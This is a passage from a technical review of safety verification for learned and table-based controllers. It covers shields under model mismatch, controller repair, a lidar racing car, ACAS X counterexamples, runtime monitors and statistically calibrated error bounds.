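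With the old shield, collisions occurred mainly when the brakes were weak or the vehicle was heavy, as the formula predicts. Updating the shield eliminated collisions at every setting. With weak brakes, the updated shield kept the vehicle farther from obstacles and intervened more often. With strong brakes, it allowed closer approaches, and the vehicle reached its goal more often.

Fine-tuning and retraining helped when the accelerating force was high, but made little difference at most other settings. Stolz and colleagues suspect that the task was too simple to reveal larger effects. They also found that more interventions did not always mean worse performance. With a lower mass or a higher accelerating force, the shield intervened more often, but the vehicle reached its goal about as often as before, or more often. An engineer who monitors only the number of interventions could therefore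 misjudge how well the controller is working.

The update copied the new mass and forces directly from the simulator. Real vehicles don't readily provide this information, so the owner of a car with worn brakes would have to measure or estimate the braking force, and an overestimate would leave some of the original danger in place. The experiment also had no noise. Stolz and colleagues did not test the networks without a shield, so their results can't show whether an outdated shield is better than none.

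*Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) reports a simulation in which a vehicle drives at 4 metres per second through 16 obstacle layouts. The planner and the safety filter, which serves as a shield, rely on models trained for a friction coefficient of 1.0. The experiment lowers the friction in the simulated plant without changing the models.

| Friction | Unsafe layouts, planner alone | Unsafe layouts, with filter | Goals reached, planner alone | Goals reached, with filter |
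|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 3 | 0 | 10 | 13 |
| 0.70 | 7 | 1 | 6 | 11 |

A filter with an outdated model can therefore still help, although it no longer prevents every failure. The evidence is weak because there were only 16 layouts. Even at the lower friction, the difference in safety has a p-value of 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

The filter also had to relax its constraints more often, in 1.4 per cent of steps at a friction of 0.85 and 1.0 per cent at 0.70, compared with 0.16 per cent when the friction matched the models. An operator might use such an increase to detect that a model no longer fits the plant, but could not use it to estimate the size of the mismatch, since the rate was higher for the smaller change in friction.

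Some shields try to adapt to unmeasured changes. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) proves that one such shield limits the average rate of safety costs over time, but this guarantee does not rule out individual unsafe states.

### Obstacles discovered on the way

Zhu and colleagues needed 392 seconds to compute a shield for the added obstacle, which is too long for a robot that has just seen an obstacle in its path. In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) do most of the computation in advance. They divide the square area the robot can see into cells. For each cell, they compute a shield that would be correct if that cell were the only obstacle.

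When the robot detects real obstacles, the tool combines the shields for the occupied cells. It keeps only the actions that all of them permit, then repeatedly removes any action that could leave the robot without a permitted next action. On the coarsest grid, this requires 400 shields, compared with 2⁴⁰⁰ if a separate shield were computed for every possible arrangement of obstacles.

The robot can't see beyond the square, so the tool treats everything outside it as an obstacle. If the newly computed shield has no safe action for the robot's current position, the robot keeps using the previous shield, which confines it to an area it has already seen. The robot therefore remains safe as long as the obstacles do not move.

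Corsi and colleagues tested the method on 70 random navigation tasks. Preparing the shields took between 3 and 19 minutes, depending on the grid. Updating them took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step on average, which was up to five times faster than computing a new shield. But the robot's model uses steps of 0.1 seconds, so many of these updates would arrive late on a real robot. In principle, the previous shield could stay in control until the update is ready, but the journey would be slower or more roundabout.

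The paper reports a safety rate of 100 per cent and calls this unsurprising, because the shields are safe by construction. The robot sometimes got stuck, which is a more informative result because a safety proof does not rule it out.

The proof also requires stationary obstacles. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) reports much less complete protection against moving ones. Its controller is a network that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. A shield reduced the share of episodes with a collision from 65.6 to 27.3 per cent and raised the share in which the robot completed its task safely from 29.4 to 50.4 per cent. The robot completed its task about as often with the shield (61.4 per cent of episodes) as without it (62.9 per cent).

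### Repairing the controller itself

Kresse and colleagues use failed safety proofs to correct the controller before deployment, so that it needs no shield. Their controllers divide the state space into cells and choose one fixed action for each, so a repair can change the action in one cell without affecting the others.

When a box of reachable states may lead to an unsafe state, the tool ReachECO searches for another action that would avoid it. If no action can, the mistake happened earlier, so the tool goes back one step and searches again, now requiring two safe steps in a row. It continues backwards until it finds a safe way forward or reaches the initial states. A solver then searches for one set of changes that satisfies all the repairs, because two repairs may need different actions in the same cell. Finally, the tool verifies the changed controller.

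The experiments tested ReachECO on five cruise control networks. Before the repair, the networks caused collisions in 12.2 to 33.4 per cent of 1,000 simulated runs. Afterwards there were none, and the tool had proved all five controllers safe for an unlimited time. The average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861, largely because each collision carries a penalty of 2,000.

The repairs also preserved more of the original behaviour than retraining did. When the states from which a collision was unavoidable were known in advance, the tool changed the action in 8 per cent of states. Retraining the same kind of controller on the failures that a verifier found also led to a proof, but changed the action in 97 per cent of states. Continuing reinforcement learning for 200,000 steps, with a reward for keeping a safe distance, produced five controllers, none of which avoided every collision in simulation.

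In a second task, a car had to drive around two obstacles. The original controller had no failures in 1,000 simulated runs, but verification found a possible violation at the third step. ReachECO changed the action in 39 cells and proved the modified controller safe after 42 seconds. The simulated runs had almost never entered some of those cells. Kresse and colleagues point out that the violation may have been a rare failure that the simulations missed, or an artefact of boxes that were larger than necessary. The simulations therefore could not establish whether the original controller was safe.

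The third task was spacecraft docking, on which all six tools in the earlier comparison had failed. ReachECO certified three controllers as safe until they docked, which took more than 850 steps, though it had the advantage of controllers designed to be easy to verify. Before its repair, the least safe of the three failed in 24 per cent of runs from the initial set. The repair changed 3,309 cells, fewer than one in 100,000.

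One of the other docking controllers passed verification without changes, but it failed in 4.4 per cent of runs that started on a circle 130 metres from the dock. The failed runs all began outside the initial set that the specification covers, so they do not contradict the proof. They show how much a certificate's practical value depends on where the spacecraft starts.

### When the simulator and the specification agree

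If a proof is correct and the simulator uses the same equations as the proof, the simulation must show no violations, whether or not those equations describe the real plant. The absence of violations is therefore not evidence that the equations are accurate. For example, a simulator that takes one Euler step per second would never show a violation for the earlier controller, which took one reading a second, although the differential equation can take x into the unsafe set within four seconds.

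Simulating a shielded controller that has been proved safe can still expose errors, since a violation would mean that the proof, the shield's code or the simulator was wrong. Simulations also measure computing time, interventions and progress towards the goal, which the safety proof doesn't determine. How much evidence of safety a run without violations adds depends on how far the simulator could have departed from the model used in the proof.

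| Study | Simulator compared with the model behind the shield or proof | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | same transition system, including after each change | none with a shield |
| Corsi and colleagues | same vehicle model, with bounded disturbances | none |
| Kresse and colleagues, cruise control | same equations of motion | none after repair |
| Stolz and colleagues, updated shield | same equations and same values | none |
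| Stolz and colleagues, old shield | same equations, different mass or forces | collisions, mainly with weak brakes or high mass |
| *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* | lower friction than the models assume | 0 and 1 of 16 layouts with the filter |

Varying the simulator's parameters, as in the last two rows, helps engineers find which errors in a specification are dangerous. For the vehicle that Stolz and colleagues simulated, overestimating the brakes matters more than underestimating them. But such tests cover only the parameters someone thought to vary. Braking force in that simulator stays constant within a run, so no setting represents brakes that weaken as they heat up.

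The cruise control that Kresse and colleagues repaired has a more obvious mismatch with real cars. Its specification allows the gap's closing speed to change at up to 100 metres per second squared, about ten times the acceleration due to gravity. At a closing speed of 20 metres per second, the car in the model can stop closing the gap within 2 metres, while a real car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 25. The repaired controllers had no collisions in 5,000 simulated runs, but the simulation used the same impossible braking as the proof.

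Performance in simulation may not carry over to hardware. In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026), a shielded robot completed its task in 61.1 per cent of episodes on hardware, a lower rate than in simulation.

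## Tests against physical systems and measured data

A safety proof carries over to a physical system if every transition that the system makes belongs to the specified transition relation. The relation may also include transitions that never happen. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) states more generally that a proof about a model implies safety only to the extent that the model is adequate. Nobody can write down all the transitions of a real car, so engineers have to test the relation on samples. One observed transition outside the relation refutes the specification, but passing any number of tests doesn't prove that the next transition will belong to it.

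### A racing car that steers by laser

Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, verified neural networks that steer a small racing car around a square loop of hallways, then used them to drive the real car. The car uses lidar, a sensor that measures the distance to the first obstacle along each of its laser rays. Ten times a second, the network receives lidar readings (21 in most of the tests) and returns a steering angle between −15° and 15°.

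The first part of the specification describes the car's motion with four variables: two for position, one for speed and one for heading. At the fixed throttle setting, the speed v changes at the rate 1.633 × (2.4 − v), so it settles at 2.4 metres per second. At full steering, the car's turning circle has a radius of about 1.7 metres. The equations leave out sideways slip, which made no significant difference to the model's predictions at these speeds.

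The second part computes each lidar reading from the car's position and heading. If a wall is d metres away and a ray meets it at an angle φ from the perpendicular, the reading is d/cos φ, up to a maximum of 5 metres. For a wall 1 metre away, the reading is 3.86 metres at 75° and 4.13 metres at 76°, so one degree of uncertainty in the heading makes this reading uncertain by 27 centimetres. Near a corner, a ray may hit either of two walls, and the verification tool has to follow both cases.

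The car starts in a strip 20 centimetres wide in the middle of the hallway. For 7 seconds, it must not come within 0.3 metres of a wall. That is enough time to take one turn and reach the middle of the next hallway.

The tool, Verisig, divided the strip into pieces 0.1 to 0.5 centimetres wide and verified each piece separately. It verified seven of the twelve networks with 21 rays, taking 1 to 2.5 hours per piece on average. Only one network with 41 rays came close, passing on 98 of 100 pieces and taking about 3.3 hours per piece on average. Neither network with 61 rays passed, and a full scan has 1,081 rays. The network accounted for only about 10 per cent of the verification time, and the motion and lidar models accounted for the rest.

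### What the real car did

Ivanov and colleagues tested each of the twelve 21-ray networks ten times in a real hallway with the same dimensions as the model. They first covered most of the reflective surfaces, then repeated the runs with the hallway unmodified. They counted a run as safe if the car did not hit a wall, a looser requirement than the 0.3 metres in the specification.

| Networks | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, hallway unmodified |
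|---|---|---|
| Seven verified | 64 of 70 | 47 of 70 |
| Five not verified | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

The verified networks would never have crashed if the specification had described the hallway correctly. With the surfaces covered, they crashed in 9 per cent of runs, and the unverified networks crashed in 10 per cent. Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification correlates strongly with safe behaviour in this setting, but the two groups crashed at almost the same rate. The high share of safe runs is better evidence for the model, which seems fairly accurate when the lidar works properly.

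In the unmodified hallway, the training algorithm mattered more than the verification result. The six networks trained with the TD3 algorithm were safe in 54 of 60 runs, while the six trained with DDPG, an older algorithm, were safe in 22 of 60. Two of the DDPG networks had passed verification, but one was safe in only two of its ten runs and the other in none. A hint of this appeared during verification, when Verisig had to use pieces of 0.2 centimetres for these two networks, compared with 0.5 for the TD3 networks. Ivanov and colleagues take a need for smaller pieces as a sign that a network may be more sensitive to its inputs.

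The model's failed assumption was that every lidar ray that hits a wall within range returns the distance to it. A real surface can reflect the ray away, and the lidar then reports that nothing is there, even if the wall is 1 metre away. Covering the hallway's surfaces did not eliminate these faults completely, and the remaining ones also caused the crashes there.

Ivanov and colleagues reproduced the problem in simulation by removing five rays at random near the corner. In these simulations, four of the networks were safe in 24, 51, 75 and 83 per cent of runs. On the real car in the unmodified hallway, the same four had been safe in 0, 4, 9 and 9 runs out of ten.

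An engineer could add this fault to the specification by allowing up to five of the 21 rays to read 5 metres at any step. But this permits 27,896 combinations of missing rays at each of 70 steps, and the specification without missing rays was already difficult for Verisig to handle. Ivanov and colleagues also failed to train a network that could cope with the missing rays, so a more accurate specification might have left them with no controller to verify.

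### The ACAS X advice table

Engineers can also compare a specification with a system designed for everyday use. ACAS X is a collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing for large aircraft. It issues advisories to pilots to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed. It is a computed table, not a learned controller. Its designers used a probabilistic model of encounters to score each advisory in each of many states, and the system generally issues the advisory with the highest score. The ACAS Xu networks that Bak and Tran tested are compressed versions of a table from the same family.

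The table defines about 29 million regions between its entries, too many for direct verification as a hybrid system. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, therefore specified the two aircraft separately. For each advisory, they worked out a region of states in which following it prevents a near mid-air collision, and proved that it does. Here a near mid-air collision means that the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The proof rests on these assumptions:

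- seen from above, both aircraft fly in straight lines at constant speed;
- the other aircraft, called the intruder, keeps its vertical speed;
- the pilot responds to a first advisory within 5 seconds and to a strengthened one within 3;
- she then accelerates vertically at g/4 or more, or g/3 for a strengthened advisory, until her vertical speed is in the advised range;
- her vertical acceleration never exceeds a fixed limit, usually g/2.

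Suppose ACAS X issues an advisory for a pilot in level flight to climb at 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second). If she stays level for 5 seconds and then accelerates at only g/4, she needs another 3.1 seconds to reach that climb rate. She gains her first 100 feet about 10.6 seconds after the advisory. The proven region has to allow for this slow response as well as for faster ones.

Jeannin and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions about the aircraft's paths weaken the guarantee. Pilots also don't always follow the advice. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen after TCAS, the predecessor of ACAS X, and air traffic control gave conflicting instructions.

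### Where the advice left the proven region

Jeannin and colleagues compared the table with their regions at 648 billion grid states, which took about eight days on 480 processor cores. They counted a state as a counterexample if the table's advisory failed the proven condition and another advisory would have met it.

The first safety condition required each advisory to be safe if the pilot followed it forever. Of the 196 billion states with no earlier advisory in force, about 15 billion (nearly 8 per cent) were counterexamples. In another 10 to 13 billion, depending on the assumptions about the pilot, no available advisory met the condition.

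Many of these counterexamples result from a deliberate design choice. ACAS X often begins with mild advice and strengthens it only if necessary, because pilots would stop accepting a system that interrupted them too often. When Jeannin and colleagues tested some of the counterexamples in the full system, later advisories resolved many of them. They therefore proved a second condition, under which an advisory is acceptable if a later one can still prevent the collision.

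This reduced the number of counterexamples to between 32 million and 899 million, a 28-fold range that depends on how the pilot is assumed to accelerate. Both figures assume that the pilot needs 5 seconds to respond to the first advisory and starts following the second after 7. The lower figure applies if the pilot hardly accelerates except as advised, and the higher one if the pilot may accelerate at up to g/2 before responding.

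In one counterexample to the first condition, the aircraft are 4,000 feet apart and approaching head-on at 200 feet per second, so they meet in 20 seconds. The intruder is 600 feet higher and descending at 25 feet per second, while the pilot's own aircraft is climbing at 33 feet per second. If both keep these vertical speeds, the intruder passes 560 feet below. But ACAS X advises the pilot not to climb. If she obeys at once, with a vertical acceleration of g/4, she levels off after gaining about 68 feet. The intruder descends 500 feet in the same 20 seconds, ending about 32 feet above her. A near mid-air collision follows unless ACAS X later strengthens or reverses its advice. The ACAS X team had independently found this behaviour in simulations and was correcting it.

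In the second example, ACAS X issues an advisory that no later advisory can correct. The pilot is descending at 2,000 feet per minute, and the intruder, 300 feet above her, is descending at 3,000. ACAS X advises her to maintain her descent. The strongest descent it can advise afterwards is 2,500 feet per minute, which is still slower than the intruder's, and the aircraft are closing so slowly that they stay within horizontal conflict range for 7 seconds. An immediate advisory to climb, or not to descend, would have let the intruder pass below.

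The check covers only the grid states, not the interpolated advice between them, and assumes perfect knowledge of both aircraft. The proven conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so some counterexamples may be harmless. The comparison tests the table against assumptions about pilots taken from earlier research on ACAS X, without testing the assumptions themselves.

Researchers have continued to use the models. In *Formally Verified Next-generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2022) analyse the system with differential game logic. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) transfers the first safety proof to a version of the region that is easier to compute. The theorem still assumes a safe start, and this assumption fails in the billions of grid states where no advisory meets the condition.

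Attempting a proof can also reveal mismatches between a specification and a simulator before anyone builds hardware. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) studied a published task in which a neural network drives a car on a highway. They proved that the car can avoid collisions indefinitely in single-lane traffic, even if its reaction time and braking force vary. They also found that the task's written specification was inconsistent with its simulator. After trying to fix the inconsistencies, they found numerous counterexamples that pointed to further problems in the simulator.

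### Checking the model while the plant runs

A runtime monitor can repeat the comparison between model and plant at every step. In *ModelPlex*, Mitsch and Platzer (2016) derive such monitors from a specification, using a water tank as an example. The controller reads the water level x at least once every ε seconds and chooses a flow into or out of the tank. The tank can drain by at most 1 litre per second. The inflow may be at most (m − x)/ε, where m is the tank's capacity, so that the tank cannot overflow before the next reading. If a 10-litre tank contains 9 litres and ε is 2 seconds, the inflow may be at most 0.5 litres per second.

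The monitor has to decide whether the previous and current states form a pair that belongs to the transition relation. In differential dynamic logic, this is the formula ⟨α⟩(x = x⁺), which means that at least one run of the model α from the previous state x ends in the observed state x⁺. Checking this directly would require solving a differential equation and searching through possible runs at every reading. ModelPlex does that work in advance. A theorem prover replaces the differential equation with its solution and simplifies the formula until only arithmetic remains:

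- −1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε
- x⁺ = x + f·t
- x ≥ 0, x⁺ ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ t ≤ ε

Here t is the time since the previous reading. The theorem prover guarantees that the simplified formula implies the original one, so every transition that passes the check belongs to the relation, and the safety proof covers it. The simplified formula may reject some transitions that the model allows, which causes unnecessary alarms.

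The model resets its clock with t := 0, but the clock then runs until the state is observed, so t need not be 0 in that state. Someone deriving the formula by hand could easily make the mistake of requiring t to be 0.

Suppose the level was 9 litres and the controller chose an inflow of 0.5 litres per second. After 2 seconds the level should be 10 litres. A reading of 9.7 fails the check and might indicate a leak or a weak pump. Real measurements never match the equation exactly, so the engineer must choose a tolerance for the monitor.

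### Why an alarm can come too late

If the inlet valve sticks and lets in 1 litre per second instead of 0.5, the tank will have received 2 litres and overflowed by the next reading, which is when the monitor first detects the fault. Checking directly for unsafe states would give no earlier warning.

Mitsch and Platzer therefore add two monitors that act before the next step. A controller monitor rejects any flow outside the permitted range, much as a shield would. A prediction monitor accounts for how far the plant might deviate from the model. If the real flow can differ from the chosen one by up to 0.1 litres per second, an inflow of 0.5 could bring the level to 10.2, so the prediction monitor accepts at most 0.4.

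The prediction monitor would not have prevented the overflow caused by the stuck valve, because the flow was off by more than 0.1. Mitsch and Platzer point out that no monitor can guarantee safety if the plant may deviate from the model without limit. The guarantee depends on a disturbance bound, as the original proof did.

The response to an alarm has a similar weakness. When a monitor's check fails, the system switches to a fallback action, but the safety proof for that action relies on the same model that the plant has just deviated from. Mitsch and Platzer describe the fallback as a best effort rather than a guarantee when there is no bound on the deviation.

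Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *Verified Controller Executables from Verified CPS Models*, tested such monitors on a small wheeled robot. Their proofs extend to the machine code, so they also cover rounding and the translation from model to program. The robot started 75 centimetres from an obstacle and drove straight towards it at up to 25 centimetres per second. One controller stopped the robot in time without the fallback. Another was designed to speed up near the obstacle, which triggered the fallback. In the hardware test, the fallback took over about 4.6 centimetres from the obstacle, and the robot stopped about 2.6 centimetres from it.

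The monitors also detected obstacles that moved in ways the model ruled out. According to the paper's text, the fallback kept the robot safe in these simulations, but a figure caption describes the violations as collisions caused by the environment. The hardware results come from one slow robot moving in a straight line, and the controllers were not learned. But the monitor treats the controller as untrusted and checks only its outputs, so it could also supervise a neural network. *Safe and Resilient Practical Waypoint-Following for Autonomous Vehicles* (Lin, Mitsch and colleagues, 2021) presents a monitor designed for a vehicle with a learned controller.

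Monitors also depend on their sensors. The small robot's distance sensor detects about 94 per cent of obstacles under typical indoor conditions, but the proof assumes correct readings. A monitor might have caught some of the racing car's missing rays, since the reading from a ray that points straight at a wall 1 metre away cannot jump to 5 metres while the car moves 24 centimetres. Near a corner, however, a ray can pass the edge of one wall and reach a more distant one, so a similar jump can be genuine. The racing car also cannot measure its position directly. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to systems whose sensors measure only part of the state.

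### Transition relations learned from data

Engineers who lack good equations for a plant can fit a model to recorded data. The model predicts a single next state for each state and action, but its predictions are never exact. To obtain a transition relation, the engineer adds an error bound and allows every next state within that distance of the prediction. Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026) note in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* that the mismatch between a fitted model and the true system is still hard to quantify.

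Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, use conformal prediction, a statistical method that derives the bound from the model's past errors. The engineer sets aside some recorded cases and measures the model's error on each. If there are 99 such cases and the bound should hold with a probability of 95 per cent, the bound is the 95th smallest error. The error on a new case from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 95 per cent chance of taking one of the first 95 and falling within the bound.

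In general, with n cases and a permitted failure probability of α, the bound is the error at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The method doesn't assume a normal distribution, unlike the earlier fit for the pendulum's disturbance. But a failure probability of one in a thousand requires at least 999 cases, and one in a billion requires almost a billion.

The argument requires the cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the old and new cases is equally likely. Consecutive steps of a single drive usually aren't, since a gust that causes an error at one step often lasts into the next. The engineer can instead treat each whole trajectory as one case. A simple way to cover a trajectory is to divide the permitted failure probability among its steps. To cover all 50 steps of a trajectory with a probability of 95 per cent, each step's bound must hold with a probability of 99.9 per cent,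 which can make the bounds very wide.

Ma and colleagues use an existing method that often gives tighter bounds. It multiplies the error at each step by a weight and takes the largest result as the trajectory's score. If the score is at most q, the error at a step with weight w is at most q/w. For example, if q is 0.03 and three steps have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, their error bounds are 0.05, 0.1 and 0.3. An optimiser chooses the weights to make q as small as possible.

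A reachability tool then computes all the states that these bounds allow and checks that none is unsafe within a fixed number of steps. The result is a lower limit on the probability that the whole trajectory is safe. Ma and colleagues also train the controller to extend the number of steps for which this guarantee holds. They tested the method on seven tasks involving a pole on a cart, lane following, drones and navigation. They report stronger provable guarantees than the competing methods, with high average rewards.

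### Bounds that always hold and bounds that usually hold

A 95 per cent bound can fail every time under particular conditions. If 4 per cent of the recorded drives took place on wet roads, the bound could be too small on every one of them and still hold on at least 95 per cent of drives overall. The percentage is an average over all conditions, so it gives no assurance about wet roads in particular.

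The stated probability of a calibrated error bound stops applying if the conditions change. If Ivanov and colleagues had calibrated a bound in the covered hallway, its probability would not have applied in the unmodified one. Replacing the controller can cause the same problem, because the new controller may take the plant into states that the recorded trajectories rarely visited.

Samari and colleagues distinguish statistical guarantees from two other kinds that can hold for every state. One relies on a limit on how quickly a quantity can change between states. Suppose an engineer tests a plant with one state variable at points 0.1 apart and finds errors of at most 0.02. If the error cannot change by more than 2 per unit of distance, it is at most 0.02 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.12 everywhere in the tested range, because no state is more than 0.05 from a tested point. The other relies on a known structure,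 such as the monotonicity that Alavi and colleagues use.

| Basis of the error bound | What must be true | When the bound holds |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on how fast the error changes | the limit is correct | at every state in the tested range |
| Known structure | the plant has that structure | at every state that the argument covers |
| Conformal prediction | old and new trajectories are exchangeable | on a new trajectory, with at least the stated probability |

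The first two kinds of bound involve no probabilities, but each depends on an assumption that finite data cannot establish. For instance, a patch of ice between two tested points could make the error change much faster than the engineer assumed.

An engineer can put any of these bounds into a specification as a disturbance. But a statistical bound, like the pendulum's fitted disturbance, cannot support a claim that the plant will never reach an unsafe state. Ma and colleagues therefore fix the number of steps and state a probability for the whole trajectory.
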